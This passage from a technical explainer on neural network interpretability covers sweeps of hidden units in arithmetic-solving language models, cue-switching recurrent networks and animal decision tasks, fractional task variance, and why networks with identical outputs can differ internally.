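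Baeumel and colleagues then plotted some of the highest-scoring units on grids of one digit against another, averaging over the remaining digits. One unit in the units-digit group responded to even answers, and one in the hundreds group responded to answers from 900 to 999. They suggest that many heuristics are fragments of digit-by-digit arithmetic, but describe this part of the work as preliminary.

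Within the usual grid, the two descriptions can be impossible to tell apart. For answers below 1,000, "between 900 and 999" and "hundreds digit 9" cover the same cells. An answer such as 1,950 would distinguish them, but Llama 3 needs more than one token to write it.

Leaving out carries creates a similar problem. Baeumel and colleagues built their main datasets so that no column of digits added up to 10 or more. Such data fill only 55 of the 100 cells in a grid of units digits. A hidden unit that responds when the digits add up to 5 then looks the same as one that responds when the answer ends in 5, because cells such as 7 + 8 are missing.

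In separate tests with carries, copying the units-digit group mostly changed the units digit without adding 1 to the tens, so the carry must depend largely on something outside that group.

### Operand plots in a production model

Operand plots for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, show how such patterns can work together. They show "features" instead of the model's own hidden units. A feature is an element of a second network, trained to imitate the original while keeping few elements active at once. The imitation is imperfect, so a clear plot of a feature is only indirect evidence about the model.

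For 36 + 59, the features form two pathways. In the approximate pathway, a feature that responds to a number near 36 plus a number near 60 feeds another that responds to sums near 92. In the exact pathway, a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 feeds another for sums ending in 5. Together, the pathways give 95. The block and lattice features therefore come before the diagonal ones, as the argument about thin diagonals suggests. When researchers suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the model's answer changed to 98, but the tens digit stayed the same.

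### Do different operations use the same units?

Addition and subtraction share their inputs, and the operator is the task cue. Every hidden unit therefore has one response surface for each operator. If a unit shows the same vertical stripes under both operators, it responds to the first number in both tasks. If its diagonals change direction, it responds to the answer. If it is active under only one operator, it is specific to that operation.

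Published overlap figures differ. For each pair of operators, Nikankin and colleagues compared the two sets of 3,200 most influential units and found that shared units made up 54% of the combined set on average. Since the two sets are the same size, about 70% of one operator's units also appear in the other's. (They describe roughly 45% of each operator's units as unique, but that figure seems to be a share of the combined set.) Baeumel and colleagues compared addition with subtraction using the top 100 units in each layer for each digit, and found overlaps of 9% to 20%.

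Both figures are well above the roughly 1% expected by chance. They probably differ because one method picks units that affect the answer in any way, while the other picks units that distinguish one digit problem from another. Neither figure shows how a shared unit behaves, because a unit could appear in both lists and still detect sums under one operator and differences under the other.

The way models represent numbers is further evidence of sharing. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a generalised helix. Interventions showed that the models rely strongly on this representation for addition and subtraction, and to some extent for multiplication, integer division and modular arithmetic. Sharing can extend to problems that don't look like arithmetic. According to Goodfire's *a geometric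 calculator*, Llama 3.1 8B works out the month six months after August by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting that to February.

A small course project compared two operations directly. Its author trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network that language models use, on both addition and subtraction modulo 79, where answers wrap around to 0 after 78. A network can do this by turning each number into an angle. If w is a multiple of 2π/79, then

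cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb).

Addition and subtraction could share the hidden units that help compute the two products, with only one sign changed between the tasks. The plotted unit had similar repeating patterns under both operators. But the outputs seemed to rely mainly on one frequency for addition and another for subtraction, which suggests partly separate mechanisms.

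This is weak evidence either way. It comes from a blog post covering three training runs, and the author calls some of the methods hacky. The post includes no subtraction-only network for comparison and no test of what happens when a unit is removed.

### The prompt is a held input

In a language model, the two numbers are only part of the input. The operator, the spacing, any words around the sum, the position of each number and any worked example are held inputs too. Every prompt in the main experiments by Baeumel and colleagues began with a solved problem, which for addition was 157 + 431 = 588. Changing any held input may change the response surface.

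Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, compared symbols, word problems and Python code as templates on three Llama models from 2024 with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The template greatly affected accuracy. On the same 2,520 multiplications, the largest model answered 75% correctly in symbols, 65% in words and 97% in code. Investigators in this area commonly keep only the prompts a model answers correctly, which leaves different gaps in the grid for each template.

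Naganna and colleagues ranked the units in the later layers separately for each template and kept those that ranked highly in all three. In the largest model, taking the top 100 to 500 units per layer from each ranking gave enough shared units to preserve nearly all of its performance on addition and subtraction when the other units in those layers were held at their average activation. Removing the shared units quickly destroyed performance, whereas removing an equal number of random units had little effect. The tests didn't alter the earlier layers or the attention heads, which move information between tokens, so they can't show that the whole calculation is the same in every template.

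They also took cases that the model solved in one template but not in another, and copied the shared units' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that most failures come from different activations in the same circuit. The experiment doesn't settle this, because late units at the final token may already carry the answer. If they do, copying them supplies the answer. The corrections would then show that both templates encode the answer compatibly, but not that the failed run would have calculated it in those units.

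The evidence that individual units keep the same role across templates is weaker. Naganna and colleagues applied the earlier labels in each template and grouped them into families, such as "range of the answer". On average, only 30.6% of the labelled shared units in the largest model had exactly the same families in all three templates. Shuffling the labels among units gave 1% to 5%, so the agreement is above chance, but a label from one template often needs revising in another. For addition, 167 shared units responded to a range of one of the numbers being added when the problem was written in symbols, compared with 96 in code and 175 in word problems.

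Some patterns carry over to very different text. The Claude feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in astronomical tables and in academic citations, where a journal's volume number helps predict the year. In one citation, replacing this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

Tokenisation also determines what can be recorded at each token. Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, so after "347 + 231 =" it only has to produce the 5 of 578. At that point, Baeumel and colleagues found a large group of units for the hundreds digit and none for the ones digit. An investigator who recorded only at the "=" sign might conclude that the model does not use the last digits, when it has not reached them yet. The sweep therefore has to continue through the later digits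 of the answer.

It makes sense to run the whole grid in at least two templates and record the activations at matching points in the answer. If running every pair twice is impractical, a random sample of pairs in the second template can at least show whether the pattern holds.

### Where reading by eye fails

Some influential units have no recognisable pattern. Nikankin and colleagues chose units that affect the answer and couldn't label 9% of them, nearly 300 per operator. In the largest model that Naganna and colleagues studied, 24% of the shared units for addition and 45% of those for division had no label. An account based only on the readable plots omits all these units.

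Having a label isn't always informative either. All the shared multiplication units had one. The overlap between their families in different templates averaged 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, but shuffling the labels among units still gave 0.57. Many units must therefore have had much the same labels before the shuffle.

Nikankin and colleagues chose their categories after looking at the plots, and acknowledge that human bias affects the definitions. A stricter approach would define the categories using half of the units and count matches in the other half. Labelling a random set of units that don't affect arithmetic would show how often the procedure finds a pattern anyway. Plotting software can also exaggerate patterns by fitting the colour scale to each plot's own range of values. A unit that varies between 0 and 0.01 then looks as striking as one that varies between 0 and 10, so the plots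 should either share a colour scale or each show their own.

A clear pattern may also have no effect on the output. In the three-unit network, the shared unit's surface is the same whether its outgoing weight to yA is 0.5 or 0, but b affects task A only in the first case. Multiplying the activation by the outgoing weight gives the unit's direct contribution, which is enough in a network with one hidden layer. In a deeper network, a unit can also act through later units. In the citation example, suppressing the 6-and-9 feature had little direct effect on the output but changed the predicted year through later features. Detecting such an indirect effect requires ablation.

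## Sweeps of networks that switch tasks on a cue

When a language model does arithmetic, the operator selects the task, and both tasks use the same two numbers. Other cued networks receive separate evidence for each task, and their answer should depend on the evidence for the task the cue selects. That evidence is called relevant, and the evidence for the other task is called irrelevant.

To sweep such a network, the investigator sets the cue to task A and runs every combination of the two kinds of evidence, then repeats them with the cue set to task B. A network with two hidden units illustrates the ideal result. Its evidence inputs, a for task A and b for task B, each lie between 0 and 1. Its cue has two inputs, c_A and c_B, and the input for the selected task is 1 while the other is 0.

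h₁ = ReLU(a − c_B)

h₂ = ReLU(b − c_A)

y = h₁ + h₂

When the cue selects task A, h₁ equals a. The cue also subtracts 1 from b, which keeps h₂ at zero, so y = a. When the cue selects task B, y = b.

| | Change in y as a goes from 0 to 1 | Change in y as b goes from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cue selects task A | 1 | 0 |
| Cue selects task B | 0 | 1 |

The curve is steep for relevant evidence and flat for irrelevant evidence. The sweep has to include both cues, because a network that always outputs a would also produce the first row. The interaction contrast, which is the effect of a under cue A minus its effect under cue B, is 1, so the cue and the evidence interact.

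The two kinds of evidence also have to vary independently. If they always favoured the same answer, a network that used only a would be right under both cues. With independent evidence and two possible answers, that network would get every trial of task A right and half the trials of task B. With an overall accuracy of 75%, it could appear to have partly learned both tasks.

Because averaging each curve over the other evidence can hide interactions, the investigator should keep the full response surface for each cue.

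The cue can also be swept. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) did this in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*. They used a recurrent network, whose hidden units feed back into one another and whose activity develops over time. The network had learned to respond either towards a remembered stimulus or in the opposite direction, depending on the cue. The researchers blended the two cues in steps of 0.05 and tracked the network's fixed points, the patterns of activity that would persist if the inputs stayed constant. While the stimulus was present, the two tasks led to different stable points. Afterwards, the network used the same ring of fixed points in both tasks to remember and report a direction. Blended cues never occurred in training, so this sweep doesn't describe the network's normal behaviour.

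### Motion and colour

The best-known cue-by-evidence experiment comes from neuroscience. In *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained two macaque monkeys to watch a cloud of moving coloured dots. Depending on a cue at the centre of the screen, the monkeys had to report either the dots' main direction or their main colour by looking at one of two targets.

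The strengths of the motion and colour signals, called coherences, varied randomly from trial to trial. For one monkey, Mante and colleagues give average levels of 5%, 15% and 50% for motion and 6%, 18% and 50% for colour. Each level could favour either answer, so motion and colour each had six values. This gave 36 combinations, or 72 conditions with the two cues. The monkeys' choices depended strongly on the relevant evidence and weakly on the irrelevant evidence, so the curves of choice against irrelevant evidence were nearly flat.

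Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a version of the same task. At every time step it received a noisy number for motion, another for colour and two cue inputs. It had to finish each trial with an output of 1 or −1. They swept the trained network at coherences of 0.03, 0.12 and 0.50 in each direction, with 200 runs per condition, or 14,400 in all. The curves for the relevant input were steep, and the irrelevant input had no effect.

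Mante and colleagues chose the amount of input noise so that the network's performance would roughly match the monkeys', so the steepness of the curves for relevant evidence isn't independent evidence that the network resembles a monkey. The separation between relevant and irrelevant evidence is more informative, since the network had to learn it.

Irrelevant evidence can get far into a network even when the output curve is flat, although it did not in the two-unit example. In recordings from the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, strong irrelevant motion had almost no effect on the choice, but it changed the activity more than relevant motion of medium strength did. In the artificial network, too, the cue left the strength of the incoming evidence unchanged.

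Mante and colleagues analysed the network's fixed points to find out how it selected evidence. With the evidence switched off, the fixed points for each cue lay approximately along a line, and the network's position on that line represented the evidence it had accumulated. The researchers started the network at a fixed point, gave it a brief pulse of motion or colour, and let it settle. A motion pulse initially moved the activity a similar distance along the line under both cues. The activity then moved further in the same direction under the motion cue, but moved back under the colour cue.

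A direction called the selection vector determines where the activity settles after a pulse. Suppose two numbers describe the pulse's initial effect, the movement along the line and the movement away from it. For a pulse of (0.5, 0.5) and a selection vector of (1, 1), the final movement along the line is 1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1. If the cue for the other task changes the selection vector to (1, −1), the final movement is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the same pulse has no lasting effect on the position along the line.

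### Separating mechanisms with timed pulses

Changing the selection vector is only one way to produce these response curves. In *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically that there are three basic mechanisms, which a network can combine. Their analysis assumes that the activity stays close enough to the line for a linear approximation to work, and that the line points in the same direction under both cues.

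In selection vector modulation, the cue changes how the network settles after a pulse. In direct input modulation, it changes how far the pulse itself moves the activity along the line. In indirect input modulation, it changes the part of the pulse at right angles to the line, which affects the position on the line only as the network settles. The following numbers give a simple example of each.

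| Mechanism | Pulse when relevant | Pulse when irrelevant | Selection vector, relevant then irrelevant | Movement along the line at first, relevant then irrelevant | Final movement, relevant then irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection vector modulation | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Direct input modulation | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
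| Indirect input modulation | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

All three mechanisms end with a movement of 1 for relevant evidence and 0 for irrelevant evidence, so a sweep that records only the final output can't distinguish them. But immediately after the pulse, the movement differs between cues only under direct input modulation.

Pagan and colleagues designed a task for rats that made this difference measurable. The rats heard a 1.3-second series of sound pulses, each from the left or right and at a high or low frequency. Depending on the cue, they had to report either which side or which frequency had more pulses. The pulses arrived at random but known times, so a regression could estimate how a pulse's effect developed after it arrived.

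They checked the method on artificial networks built to use known mixtures of the mechanisms. The networks' choice curves looked similar, as did their average activity sorted by the strength of the evidence, but their pulse responses differed. With direct input modulation, the difference between the cues appeared at once. With the other two mechanisms, selection vector modulation and indirect input modulation, it grew gradually from zero, so this test can't separate those two. An investigator can separate them in an artificial network by calculating the selection vectors, but can't observe these vectors directly in an animal.

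When Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks in the usual way with different random seeds, the solutions clustered around selection vector modulation and didn't cover the full range of possible mechanisms. So a task may not require a mechanism, even if every seed produces it.

In some of the seven rats with neural recordings, the difference between the cues appeared quickly, and in others it developed slowly. It could also be fast for location and slow for frequency in the same rat. Recordings from monkeys also leave the mechanism open. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted them equally well with a model whose internal dynamics changed with the cue and with one whose inputs changed slightly with the cue.

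The speed of selection also affects behaviour. If selection is slow, a pulse just before the decision has nearly the same effect whether or not it is relevant, whereas if selection is immediate, relevant and irrelevant pulses differ as much in their effects late in the trial as early on. Pagan and colleagues measured this from the rats' choices and found that it correlated with the neural measure at −0.73. A negative correlation is expected because a difference that grows after a pulse is smaller for pulses closer to the decision. They used pulses from the first half of each trial for the neural measure and from the second half for the behavioural one, so that the same pulses couldn't create a spurious correlation. The result is encouraging, but it is based on only 14 points, two from each rat.

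In an artificial network, the investigator can measure the effect of one extra pulse without regression, by running the network with and without the pulse, using the same noise in both runs, and subtracting the results. The swept input is the time of the pulse. For 13 pulse times, two kinds of evidence and two cues, this takes 52 runs with a pulse and two without.

### Fractional task variance

A cue-by-evidence sweep produces a response surface for every hidden unit under each cue. Fractional task variance condenses them into one number that compares how much the unit responds in each task:

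FTV = (Var_A − Var_B) / (Var_A + Var_B)

Var_A is the variance of the unit's activation over the stimuli of task A, and Var_B is the same for task B. The result ranges from 1, for a unit that varies only in task A, to −1, for one that varies only in task B.

For example, suppose the cue only partly suppresses a hidden unit, so that h = ReLU(a − 0.5c_B).

| | a = 0 | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
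| Cue selects task A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.167 |
| Cue selects task B | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.056 |

The fractional task variance is (0.167 − 0.056) / (0.167 + 0.056) = 0.5, so the unit's variance is three times as large in task A as in the other task.

The score doesn't show what a unit responds to. If a and b have equal ranges, a unit that always follows a scores 0, and so does a unit that switches from following a under cue A to following b under cue B. A unit that stays at 1 under cue A and at 0 under cue B has no variance in either task, so its score is undefined, even though it might be the unit that switches the whole network between tasks.

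The measure comes from Yang and colleagues (2019), who trained a single network on 20 tasks and found clusters of units that specialised in particular groups of tasks. Networks that instead used tanh, an S-shaped activation function with values between −1 and 1, didn't show such clusters. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, re-examined the difference with networks trained on 11 of these tasks. Some networks used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, and others used tanh.

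Saha and colleagues compared a task called Anti, which requires a response in the opposite direction to a stimulus, with DM1, which requires reporting the stronger of two stimuli. The absolute value of the fractional task variance averaged 0.74 for softplus units and 0.39 for tanh units. A unit at 0.74 has 6.7 times as much variance in one task as in the other, and a unit at 0.39 has 2.3 times as much. They classed 74% of the softplus units as specialised and 30% of the tanh units.

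They argue that such figures understate modularity, because a network can separate two tasks without giving them separate units. Suppose a signal p varies only in task A, a signal q varies only in task B, and both have the same variance. If two hidden units compute p + q and p − q, each unit varies equally in both tasks and has a fractional task variance of 0. But half their sum is p and half their difference is q, so each task still has its own combination of the units.

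Saha and colleagues looked for such combinations by searching for two parts of the hidden activity, one whose removal would damage only Anti and another whose removal would damage only DM1. They scored the separation, with 0 meaning no separation.

| Parts made from | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Single units, chosen by fractional task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Perpendicular combinations of units | 0.73 | 0.37 |
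| More general linear combinations | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The tanh result supports their argument, since removing single units revealed no separation and removing combinations did. But even the best score for tanh is below the single-unit score for softplus, so the choice of activation function still seems to matter. The search also has more freedom when it can combine units, so Saha and colleagues guard against this by testing on new data. Applying the same search to an untrained network would show how much separation comes from training. Anti and DM1 are an easy case, chosen because they share no computational requirements.

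### Comparing tasks by their response to perturbations

Fractional task variance measures how much a unit varies, but not whether that variation affects anything later. Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, studied those effects directly. The Green's operator is a large table that shows how a small change in the network's activity at one moment affects its activity at every later moment. Two tasks are similar by this measure if small changes spread through the network in similar ways in both.

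Hazelden analysed a network with 256 units that had learned the 15 tasks used by Driscoll and colleagues. Earlier work had identified which pairs of task parts used the same computations. Hazelden tested how well each similarity measure picked out those pairs, where a score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Similarity measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Task variance | 0.941 |
| Green's operator | 0.920 |
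| Covariance of hidden activity | 0.852 |
| Local growth or decay of perturbations | 0.785 |

Task variance therefore did slightly better, and it is much simpler to calculate. The test may favour it, because Driscoll and colleagues had used a version of task variance to find the shared computations. Hazelden presents the Green's operator as a complement to the other measures and doesn't claim that it is better overall.

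Its main advantage is that it shows when an influence acts. After training, long-range effects made up 35% of the total response in a task with a memory delay, but only 2% in a task that required an immediate reaction. Before training, the share was about 0.05% in both. Task variance can show that a unit carries information during a delay, but not whether disturbing the unit then would change later activity.

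### Confounds

**Time within the trial** can make tasks look similar or different for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In Hazelden's test, shuffling the labels only among conditions from the same part of the trial still gave a score of 0.812. About three-quarters of the Green's operator's advantage over chance therefore came from timing within the trial.

Fractional task variance has the same problem. Suppose a unit has a variance of 0.2 during a one-second stimulus in both tasks, but task B continues with a three-second delay in which the unit is silent. Averaged over the whole trial, the variance is 0.2 in task A and 0.05 in task B. The fractional task variance is then 0.6, even though the unit responds identically to the stimulus in both tasks. Driscoll and colleagues avoid this by calculating task variance separately for each period of the trial.

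Even a single period may contain more than one pattern of activity. Aoi, Mante and Pillow (2020) found in *Prefrontal cortex exhibits multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* that activity in monkeys' prefrontal cortex first built up in a straight line and later rotated. The time of measurement also affects comparisons between systems. In the experiments by Mante and colleagues, signals from the motion and colour inputs faded in the monkeys before the dots disappeared but persisted in the network, so a measurement at the end of the stimulus would exaggerate the difference between the monkeys and the network.

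Noise makes specialised units look less specialised. Suppose a unit's variance due to the evidence is 0.09 in task A and 0.01 in task B, so its fractional task variance is 0.8. Independent noise with a variance of 0.05 raises the totals to 0.14 and 0.06, which lowers the fractional task variance to 0.4. Driscoll and colleagues trained their networks with noise but switched it off for the analysis.

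If the investigator records only choices, switching off the noise can hide the effect of irrelevant evidence. Suppose the output under cue A is a + 0.1b, where a is the relevant evidence and b the irrelevant evidence, and the network chooses according to the output's sign. If a and b each take the values ±0.03, ±0.12 and ±0.50, b changes the choice in only 2 of the 36 combinations, where a is weakest and b is strongest in the opposite direction. The output before the choice shows the effect of b in all 36.

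**Unequal stimulus ranges** can also create apparent specialisation. If a unit's activity always equals the relevant evidence, and a runs from −1 to 1 while b runs from −0.5 to 0.5, with values spread in the same way, its variance is four times as large in task A. Its fractional task variance is therefore 0.6, although it responds to the relevant evidence in the same way in both tasks. Giving both kinds of evidence the same numerical range removes this effect for hidden units, but it may leave one task harder than the other. Mante and colleagues instead adjusted the coherences to make the two tasks equally difficult for the monkeys.

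Tasks such as Anti and DM1 have no obvious common range, because Anti depends on a direction and DM1 on a difference in strength. The values of 0.74 and 0.39 therefore depend partly on the choice of stimuli. The comparison between softplus and tanh is safer, because it uses the same pair of tasks for both.

**An irrelevant input that never appeared in training** is a more serious problem. In *Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures*, Petri, Musslick and colleagues (2017) trained networks by activating one task cue and one stimulus feature from that task's set. When two tasks used different sets of features, the network never had to ignore the other task's features.

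A network trained this way might compute y = a + b and ignore the cue. When the cue selects task A, b is zero, so the sum is a, which is the correct answer. The same holds for task B with the inputs swapped. A full sweep would show that the irrelevant curve is as steep as the relevant one, but it would test the network under conditions that never occurred in training.

Calculating fractional task variance over the training stimuli would be misleading here. The hidden unit ReLU(a) varies in task A and stays at zero in task B, so it scores 1, which wrongly suggests that the cue switched it off. When a varies under both cues, the score is 0.

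Sampling both kinds of evidence independently during training avoids this problem. Lin (2024) did this in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, which adapts the motion-and-colour task for GPT-2, an early language model, by writing each trial as text.

Sometimes the stimuli make the cue unnecessary, even when the network receives it on every trial. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five decision tasks. For four of the tasks, the networks developed a shared internal context and the cue became largely redundant. Changing only the cue in such a network may leave its response curves almost unchanged. To find out what controls the response, the investigator can present the same stimuli under each cue, then present stimuli from different tasks under the same cue, and mark the combinations that were not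 in training.

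## Why matching response curves do not settle the internal structure

Two networks can give the same outputs for every input and still combine their inputs differently inside. Four hidden units are enough to show this for two tasks. Both networks below take a and b as inputs and compute yA = a and yB = b.

| | Separate network | Mixed network |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | ReLU(a) | ReLU(a + b) |
| h₂ | ReLU(−a) | ReLU(−a − b) |
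| h₃ | ReLU(b) | ReLU(a − b) |
| h₄ | ReLU(−b) | ReLU(b − a) |
| yA | h₁ − h₂ | ½(h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄) |
| yB | h₃ − h₄ | ½(h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + h₄) |

The algebra uses the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which holds for every number z. In the separate network, this gives yA = a and yB = b directly. In the mixed network, it gives h₁ − h₂ = a + b and h₃ − h₄ = a − b. Half their sum is a, and half their difference is b.

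No output sweep can distinguish the two networks, even with a finer grid, a wider range or joint variation of the inputs, because their outputs are the same for every input. Any measure calculated from the outputs is also the same for both, and the cross-task effect and interaction contrast are zero in each network.

The hidden units do differ. In a sweep of a with b held at 0.5, they take these values:

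| a | Separate: h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Mixed: h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | yA, yB in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 1.5 | −1, 0.5 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5 |

The mixed network has kinks at a = −0.5 and a = 0.5, but they cancel in the outputs. At a = −0.5, for example, h₁ switches on as h₂ switches off, and each gives yA the same slope on the side where it is active. This is a harder case than the mixing matrix in the compressed-computation networks, because the twins agree at every output, while the mixing matrix would have appeared in the outputs that didn't match the swept input.

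### How much freedom a function leaves

Each pair of units in the twins passes on a number unchanged, so both networks are in effect linear. A two-layer linear network computes y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are its weight matrices. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, changes the hidden layer but not the output, because (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁. In the twins, Q turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b), and Q⁻¹ takes the half-sum and half-difference. There are infinitely many other choices of Q, so infinitely many networks give the same outputs.

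In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived every pair of weight matrices that minimises the squared error of a two-layer linear network on given training data. In most of these solutions, the hidden activity can take almost any form that keeps the information needed for the task. In one example, where the network had to place items in a hierarchy, they chose weights that made the hidden activity trace the shape of an elephant.

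The freedom shrinks if the weights must also have the smallest possible sum of squares. The training data then determine how similar the hidden activity is for each pair of inputs, so the hidden activity can vary only by a rotation or reflection. The twins differ in this way. Dividing the mixed network's incoming weights by √2 and multiplying its outgoing weights by √2 makes its squared weights add up to 8, the same as in the separate network. Weight decay therefore does not favour either twin.

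Good performance on new data doesn't narrow down the internal structure much either. Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights forces the hidden activity to reflect the task, but low test error and robustness to noise in the inputs do not. They also trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits and then reshaped its hidden activity for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Their analysis shows which hidden representations are possible, regardless of the learning algorithm, but not how often ordinary training produces ones that don't reflect the task.

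### The same picture from different hidden units

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares real networks whose outputs match. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs a colour. Running the network at every pixel sweeps the two coordinates jointly, and the resulting response surface is a picture. Each hidden unit's response surface can also be viewed as a picture.

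One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved networks by repeatedly choosing the pictures they liked. Kumar and colleagues trained the same architecture from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. The two pictures are effectively identical, but the hidden units are very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show irregular, finely detailed patterns, and the symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers.

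They then varied the weights instead of the inputs. Changing certain single weights in the evolved network altered one feature, such as the height of the mouth, and the picture was still a recognisable skull. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. They selected the examples in the paper to show both networks at their best, but published the full set.

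Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means disconnected parts of the network handle what should be one regularity, here the two halves of a symmetrical face. "Entangled" means features that should be independent affect each other. They contrast this with a unified factored representation, which handles each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. They worry that fracture and entanglement could make a network worse at generalising, creating new things and continuing to learn, even if its current outputs are perfect.

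The twins show how this could happen in learning. Suppose that one step of gradient descent, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a loss of half the squared error, trains task A towards an output of 2 at a = 1, b = 0. In the separate network, yB stays the same for every input because the units that feed it don't feed yA, so their weights don't change. In the mixed network, the step raises the weights from a into h₁ and h₃ from 1 to 1.05, which moves yB from 2 to 2.025 at a = 1, b = 2. This effect of training one task on the other could not be predicted from the original outputs.

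Single units may be the wrong things to look at. In the mixed network, ½(h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄) always equals a, so task A does have its own combination of units, much like those Saha and colleagues found in tanh networks. Kumar and colleagues considered this possibility for the skull, so they looked at the main combined directions of hidden activity. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the units are combined. The trained network still showed signs of fracture and entanglement.

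The presence of fractured representations in large models remains a hypothesis. One piece of evidence is that GPT-3, an early large language model, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. This fits a fractured representation of addition, although one shared mechanism could also have failed on less familiar wording. GPT-4 answered correctly with both kinds of object. Kumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out a fractured representation, since the trained skull network also gives correct outputs everywhere. By the same reasoning, output tests can't confirm the hypothesis once a model stops making mistakes. Kumar and colleagues also accept that more data might eventually unify a fractured representation.

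Later work suggests that gradient descent doesn't have to produce such disorder. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) used gradient descent to train two networks to draw the same butterfly. One had an extra penalty that favoured hidden activity a separate network could easily compress. The butterflies were nearly identical, but the penalised network's hidden units followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely. Sheppard and colleagues leave the implications for language models to future research. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) is evidence against a general tendency towards entanglement. It used synthetic sequences for which a joint representation would vary in 242 dimensions and a factored one in 10, and reports that transformers learned the factored one.

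### What a finite experiment can certify

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of the problem of matching outputs. It begins with two small noisy networks whose units are either on or off. The first is a recurrent network of four units, where each unit computes at every step whether an odd number of the other three are on, and is right between 78% and 85% of the time. The second is a feed-forward chain in which each unit copies the previous one and is right 69.7% of the time.

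The investigator sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later. In the recurrent network, the starting state of each of the other three units enters the calculation twice and cancels out, so the output depends only on the input. In both networks, the output matches the input 57.8% of the time, so no number of these trials can distinguish them.

Their internal organisation nevertheless differs in integrated information, a measure from a theory of consciousness. This is roughly how much influence a system's parts would lose over one another if the system were cut up. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network has a feed-forward twin of this kind for any chosen delay. Each twin matches only at that delay, so a different recording may reveal the difference. In the example, recording one suitable internal unit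 gives 20-to-1 odds in favour of the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

The theory explains these numbers with a quantity called information distance. Of all the mechanisms that would make a claim about the real mechanism false, one is the hardest to rule out because it would produce the most similar data. The information distance is the average evidence that each trial provides against this rival if the investigator divides the trials among the possible measurements in the best way.

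If the distance to a rival is zero, the rival produces exactly the same data, and more trials don't help. A test that asserts false claims at most 5% of the time can then assert a true claim at most 5% of the time. If the distance is D > 0, a test that is sure to eventually assert the true claim needs at least log(1/α)/D trials on average, where α is the permitted error rate and the logarithm is natural. At α = 0.05, that is 30 trials for a distance of 0.1 and 300 for a distance of 0.01.

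The claim that no hidden unit takes both inputs is true of the separate twin network and false of the mixed one. The two networks have the same outputs, so the distance between them is zero when only outputs are measured. Recording h₁ at a = 1, first with b = 0 and then with b = 1, distinguishes these two networks, because h₁ is 1 both times in the separate network but 1 and then 2 in the mixed one. In an unknown network, a single hidden unit that responds to both inputs would refute the claim, but establishing it requires checking every hidden unit.

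Incomplete recordings can also leave the internal structure undetermined. In one four-unit network with one unit unrecorded, the one-step data fit a wide range of mechanisms, whose integrated information ran from 0 to 1.13 bits. A sweep that records only some of the hidden units may therefore still have an information distance of zero for a claim about the whole layer.

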